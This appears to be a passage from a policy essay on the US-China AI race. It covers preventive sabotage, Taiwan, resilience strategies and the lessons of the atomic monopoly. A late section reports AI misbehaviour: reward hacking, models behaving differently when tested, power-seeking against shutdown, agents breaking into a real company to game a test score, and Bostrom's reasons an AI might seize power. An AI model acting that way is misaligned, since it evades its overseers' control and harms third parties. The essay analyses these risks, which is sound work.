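| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability relative to follower's | Time for the leader's systems to become ten times as capable |
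|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 13 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 3.3 months |
| 12 days | about 33,000 times | 40 days |

Suppose the follower needs three months to work out what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out. If capability doubles every four months, it has time to respond but little to fear. If capability doubles every 12 days, it may understand the danger only when it is too late. The risk of an attack is probably highest between these two speeds, when the gap is large enough to alarm the follower and it can still act. Delaney similarly thinks that an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would give China time to respond. MIRI notes that some people expect it to be faster.

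The follower may also be able to keep up without an attack, for example by stealing the leader's model. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that theft is a kind of sabotage, because it reduces the capability gap without destroying anything. Tighter US chip controls and more secure laboratories would lengthen the US lead but leave China with fewer alternatives to an attack.

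A country much further behind may be more dangerous than China. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to sabotage the leader than China does, because it has nuclear weapons but no AI industry that could catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that such a country might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's project or stealing its best models.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

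China could blockade Taiwan to slow American AI without attacking American territory. China would lose chips too, but export controls already deny it most of the best ones, so the United States would probably lose more. China might also fear that an American lead in AI would put Taiwan permanently out of its reach. Fearon describes this situation, in which a state fights because it expects a worse bargain later.

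Like a ban on chip sales, a blockade would work too slowly to stop an intelligence explosion that had already begun. China would have to act a year or more in advance, when it would be least certain that the danger was real. It would also risk war with the United States, which deliberately leaves unclear whether it would defend Taiwan. MIRI uses this policy as an example of deterrence. Although the American response is uncertain, an invasion of Taiwan would be obvious, whereas a rival's move towards superintelligence might not be.

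A war over Taiwan could also start for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to data centres. Delaney points out that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once the country was already at war with China.

### Making it safer to be behind

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) proposes a different approach, in which the United States prepares to survive the arrival of AGI whoever builds it first, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to knock out and develop defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that coming second would not be a disaster.

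In the earlier example, good defences might leave the weaker side with a 15% chance next year instead of 1%. Waiting would then be worth 15 and war today only 10, so the weaker side would wait. It would not have to trust the stronger side's promises, because its safety would depend on its own defences.

Mazarr similarly proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to watch its rivals' progress closely, keep investing so that it never falls far behind, disperse its data centres, and prepare essential services to run during an attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, argues that a resilient country could lose the race to advanced AI and still pull ahead later.

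This approach conflicts with MAIM over whether states should protect their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive, heavily protected project would panic rivals, who could no longer stop it. Mazarr thinks protection would calm both sides, since neither could expect to gain from attacking first. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough gives one country complete dominance. If he is wrong, protecting data centres could make an attack more likely, because the state that is behind might strike before the protection was finished.

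Rideout is also a plan for the United States, which is currently ahead. It would help the United States if China took the lead, and it would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, but it would not make China feel safer about being behind. To feel safer, China would need its own defences, including a reliable nuclear deterrent, and the United States would have to refrain from using AI to undermine them.

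## Could the leader make its advantage last?

A six-month lead in AI would probably not last unless the leader used it. If the United States built superintelligence and then held back, China would have a similar system six months later and could use it to defend itself. To make its advantage last, the United States would have to stop China's project, bind China by an agreement, or grow so fast that China's catching up no longer mattered. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did none of these. If a state could stay in control of superintelligence, it might find it easier to use than the bomb.

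### Three ways to use six months

The United States could try to stop China's project by sabotaging or destroying its data centres, but a single attack would only delay it. If the attack set China back three months, the United States would have nine months alone instead of six. To keep China from advancing, the United States would have to set it back a month every month without starting a nuclear war.

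The leader would also have to watch more and more places. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 100 in a little over six years. Satellites can find a building that holds 100,000 chips, but 100 chips fit in a small room. A superintelligence could presumably help with the search, but the search would have to cover allies and American citizens as well as China.

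An agreement would be a less dangerous way to make the lead last, but a rival that expects to catch up in six months has a good reason to stall, because every month of talks improves its position. The leader would have to offer the rival more than it could get by waiting, or threaten to use the advantage before losing it. Inspectors would also have to start work before the six months ran out. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and almost two months later it was still unclear who would staff it.

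Economic growth is too slow to turn a lead of months into lasting dominance unless factories can copy themselves within weeks. If output doubles once a year, a six-month head start gives the leader only 1.4 times its rival's output.

A leader might also combine force with agreement. Kokotajlo suggests that a project that kept control of its AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects instead of taking over the world. Other states would probably accept such a ban more readily than American rule, but they would still have to trust whoever controlled the one permitted project.

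### Four years alone with the bomb

The American atomic monopoly lasted from the first test, on 16 July 1945, until the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. That is about eight times as long as a six-month lead, and during that time the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Both facts should have made the monopoly easier to exploit than a lead over China would be today.

The official figures for American bombs come from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, but each one up to 1950 is the average of the official figures for that year and the next, so they are probably the same data moved from the middle of the year to the end. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the anti-nuclear campaign CNDP India, continues the higher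 series and adds estimates for the Soviet Union.

| Year | American bombs, official figure | American bombs, higher series | Soviet bombs, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 1,005 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 1,436 | 120 |

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. In April 1947 it probably had the parts for seven, and it had not assembled any of them. It built about 70% of its 1949 arsenal in a single year, so the monopoly ended just as it was getting enough bombs to matter in a war.

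The American lead in bombs kept growing after that, from 234 in 1949 to more than 1,300 in 1953 in the higher series. But the follower did not need as many bombs as the leader. In 1945, Time's *Atomic Age* had argued that having more bombs than anyone else meant little, since 500 would be as decisive as 50,000. A follower in AI might similarly need only a system good enough to protect its weapons and networks, even if the leader's was far better.

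### Strike first or share control

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, describes two ways the United States could have made its nuclear monopoly permanent. It could have built up its arsenal, threatened the Soviet Union and, if the threat failed, destroyed the Soviet nuclear industry. Or it could have used the monopoly to create a world government that alone had nuclear weapons.

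Preventive war had supporters with very different politics. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a socialist who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, favoured it at times. So did John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, who was on the right. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes von Neumann's answer to those who wanted to bomb the Soviets soon: "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?"

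The American government tried a version of the peaceful route. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international agency control atomic energy everywhere. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their veto over punishments for cheating. The United States would hand over its bombs, but only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban and destroy all atomic bombs.

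Neither side would go first. According to Dialogue Review, Stalin also saw that the Western powers could outvote him on the Security Council, and without a veto he could not have blocked their decisions. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further. The talks had taken more than six months, which is as long as the American lead in AI.

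Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many early proposals for international nuclear control started from the fact that nuclear energy can serve peace or war, so an agency would have to control mines and reactors as well as bombs. Such control is harder still for AI, because the same model can run a company's accounts and look for flaws in military software.

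### How the monopoly ended

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes the question of how soon other countries would get the bomb as a crucial driver of American policy. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the subject for the National Security Archive, reports that the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, though it allowed that mid-1950 was possible. The mid-1953 estimate was almost four years too late. James Chadwick, the chief British adviser on the bomb, came closer in 1945, when he said any country with the raw materials could build one in five years without American help. The Soviet Union took four years, and Burr says spying on the American project saved it a year or two.

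The United States might easily have missed the Soviet test. Its network for detecting nuclear explosions had begun routine operation only that spring. On 3 September 1949, filters on an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust. This was the network's 112th alert. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111. Scientists analysed the dust, the British sent up their own planes, and the US Navy found traces in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington. On 20 September, when this work was almost finished, CIA analysts who knew nothing of it repeated the estimate that the first Soviet bomb would probably come in mid-1953. President Truman announced the test three days later.

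A rival's superintelligence would be harder to detect. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that AI has no equivalent of those air filters, and that neither side is likely to know exactly when the other has crossed the threshold. A leader that planned to act in the last month of its lead would need to know when its lead would end. In 1949, American planners who trusted their intelligence believed their lead would last nearly four more years, but it was already over.

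### Why the monopoly achieved so little

The shortage of bombs only partly explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in response, and American bombs could not have stopped it quickly. American intelligence also knew little about the Soviet nuclear programme's location or progress, so an attack might have missed important parts of it. Stalin sped up the programme in response to the threat, giving it the highest priority after Hiroshima.

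The bomb was also hard to use as a threat to win smaller demands. In June 1948, less than three years after the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. American and British planes supplied the city until the Soviets lifted the blockade almost a year later, and the United States did not use the bomb.

The strongest restraint was probably moral and political. According to *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, a chapter of *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, many Americans by 1949 saw the bomb as a weapon for aggressors and surprise attacks, which conflicted with American constitutional and military practice. They also saw it as a cheap way to keep order, which suited a government that wanted to deter a war rather than start one.

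Whether an advantage is decisive depends on its holder's values, according to the discussion in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. A ruler prepared to kill millions of people in peacetime might have had a decisive advantage in 1949 or 1950, when Truman did not. The chance disappeared within a few years. That discussion gives an estimate of 300 to 400 Soviet warheads by 1953, about three times the estimate in the table. Burr reports that at the end of 1951 the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs it could deliver, and that it began producing them in quantity in 1953. On any of these figures, a preventive war would soon have meant losing some of the attacker's own or its allies' cities.

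The United States let its four-year nuclear monopoly lapse, but it had few bombs for most of that time and strong reasons not to use them, so its example does not show that a monopoly is useless. A leader in AI would have only six months and would face a rival that can already retaliate.

### The hydrogen bomb

The race for the hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel to AI, because by then the follower had nuclear weapons too. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb nine months later, in August 1953 (Wilson Center, *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*). But that bomb drew most of its energy from fission and released about 0.4 megatons, against 10.4 for the American device. The Soviets first tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the kind that can be made almost arbitrarily powerful, in late 1955 (eyewitness account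 in National Security Archive, 2018). Measured by that test, the American lead was three years, the figure that Bostrom uses.

Neither figure accounts for whether the bombs could be delivered. The American device of 1952 was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. The United States tested a design light enough for an aircraft in March 1954, less than 21 months before the Soviet Union tested its two-stage bomb. The lead was nine months, about 21 months or three years, depending on which tests one compares.

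The American lead in hydrogen bombs produced a large gap in explosive power while it lasted. The total yield of the American arsenal rose from 73 megatons in 1953 to 2,880 in 1955, almost 40 times as much, although the number of weapons only doubled. The Soviet Union remained independent and kept building its own arsenal. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) lists the hydrogen bomb among several American advances, such as smaller warheads and more accurate missiles, that the Soviet Union eventually matched. Norris concludes that the superiority "could never be sustained or taken advantage of". Unlike a hydrogen bomb, however, superintelligence might help the leader find its rival's submarines or shoot down its missiles.

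### Would superintelligence be easier to use?

Bostrom thinks it might. According to Dialogue Review, he gives three reasons why an AI could exploit an advantage that people let pass.

An AI may be more willing to gamble than a government. Suppose a country controls half the world and has a 60% chance of winning the rest by force, but will lose everything if it fails. On average it would end up with 60% of the world, more than it has now. Almost any government would still refuse the gamble, because losing what it has would be much worse than failing to gain more. An AI that cared only about the expected amount of resources would accept.

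People who plan to seize power need allies, who may disagree about the plan, demand a larger share of power or betray it. A single AI system, or many copies with the same goals, might not have this problem.

The last reason is that a first strike in the late 1940s would have killed enormous numbers of people and might have lacked public support. If a superintelligence could disarm every other country without killing anyone, a government would have far fewer reasons to hold back.

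Only the argument about cost clearly applies to a state that uses AI as a tool. Its leaders would still make the decision, and they would have the usual human fear of losing everything. A six-month lead would probably not be enough to disarm a nuclear power, let alone without bloodshed. The arguments about gambling and unity mostly describe an AI that acts for itself, so they are better reasons to expect an AI to seize power than to expect the United States to do so.

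The Modern War Institute adds another difference between AI and the atomic bomb, which works against the leader. The bomb changed world politics within days because everyone could see what it had done to Hiroshima. Even a very powerful AI might have little visible effect for years if armies and firms adopted it slowly. The leader's rival might then neither surrender, as Japan did after Hiroshima, nor be frightened enough to sign a treaty.

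### Who would hold the advantage?

Unlike an atomic bomb, a superintelligent AI could have aims of its own. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence could end with the AI in charge instead of either country. A state with a decisive advantage might come to rule a world that now has no ruler, but if the AI escaped the state's control, the AI might rule instead.

The leader might lose control of its own AI for several reasons. Developers train AI with rewards that only approximate what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A system can behave well in training for reasons its developers do not know, then act differently in use. Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would probably try to gain power and to keep people from switching it off.

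None of this makes a takeover certain. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such AI would not have to be superintelligent, and it could seek power without gaining it.

Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test scored them. OpenAI's report says the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

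This is limited evidence about superintelligence, because the agents had been told to hack something, they were pursuing a score rather than lasting power, and people were able to contain them. But it does show that a leading laboratory can lose control of its systems for days without knowing it. During an intelligence explosion, a week's delay in noticing could matter much more.

A race makes such failures more likely because it rewards whoever takes the greatest risk. Even careful projects can together create a large risk of disaster. Suppose five projects each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one releases it is then 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

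Leopold Aschenbrenner sees the same danger but concludes that the United States should race. He argues that a healthy lead would let it use some months for safety work during the intelligence explosion, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A longer lead does leave more room for caution, but any months used for safety cannot also be used to secure dominance.

Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes China would not attack first and the United States could then frighten the Chinese government into accepting its terms or overthrow it without unacceptable losses. The plan also assumes that the American government cares about safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. A later administration might care more, but that would not answer the objection about China.

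Faster AI progress can make a leader more likely to gain a decisive advantage, but also more likely to lose control of its AI. Suppose, for illustration, that slow progress gives the United States a 20% chance of a decisive advantage and a 90% chance of keeping control of its AI, so that its chance of dominance is 18%. In a fast intelligence explosion, the figures might be 80% and 40%, which would raise its chance of dominance to 32%. A government that cared only about its chance of dominance would prefer the explosion, even though the chance of losing control would rise from 10% to 60%.

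The leader can reduce one part of this danger without giving up its lead. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share methods for controlling AI in the same way. Some of those methods might also make a rival's AI more useful, so a government would have to choose carefully what to share.

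### Power at home

Even if the AI does obey, someone has to give it orders, and that might be a president, a few officials or the head of a company. The American government owned the first atomic bombs and the factories that made them, whereas private companies are building the most advanced AI.

A ruler today depends on many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak or delay, and workers can strike. If AI did most of their work, a ruler could govern without their consent. Unity would help a superintelligence use its advantage abroad, but it would also remove these domestic checks on the ruler. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a foreign dictatorship permanent, and Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States.

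Other countries have to take this into account when they decide whether to live with American dominance. In the earlier bargaining example, China could get 10 by fighting today, or 15 by waiting if the United States could bind itself to a generous promise. Now suppose that a small group might seize power in Washington, break the promise and leave China with 1. China would do better to fight if it thought the chance of this was more than about 36%. Courts, elections and a free press therefore not only protect Americans but also give foreigners some reason to believe that an American promise will outlast the people who made it.

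Allies face a similar problem, although they have less reason to fear the present government. Britain or Japan might welcome American superiority over China but hesitate to help create a power that no later president would have to share. They could ask for a copy of the AI, a veto over its use abroad, or their own inspectors in the data centres. Any of these would make American dominance easier for them to accept but less complete.
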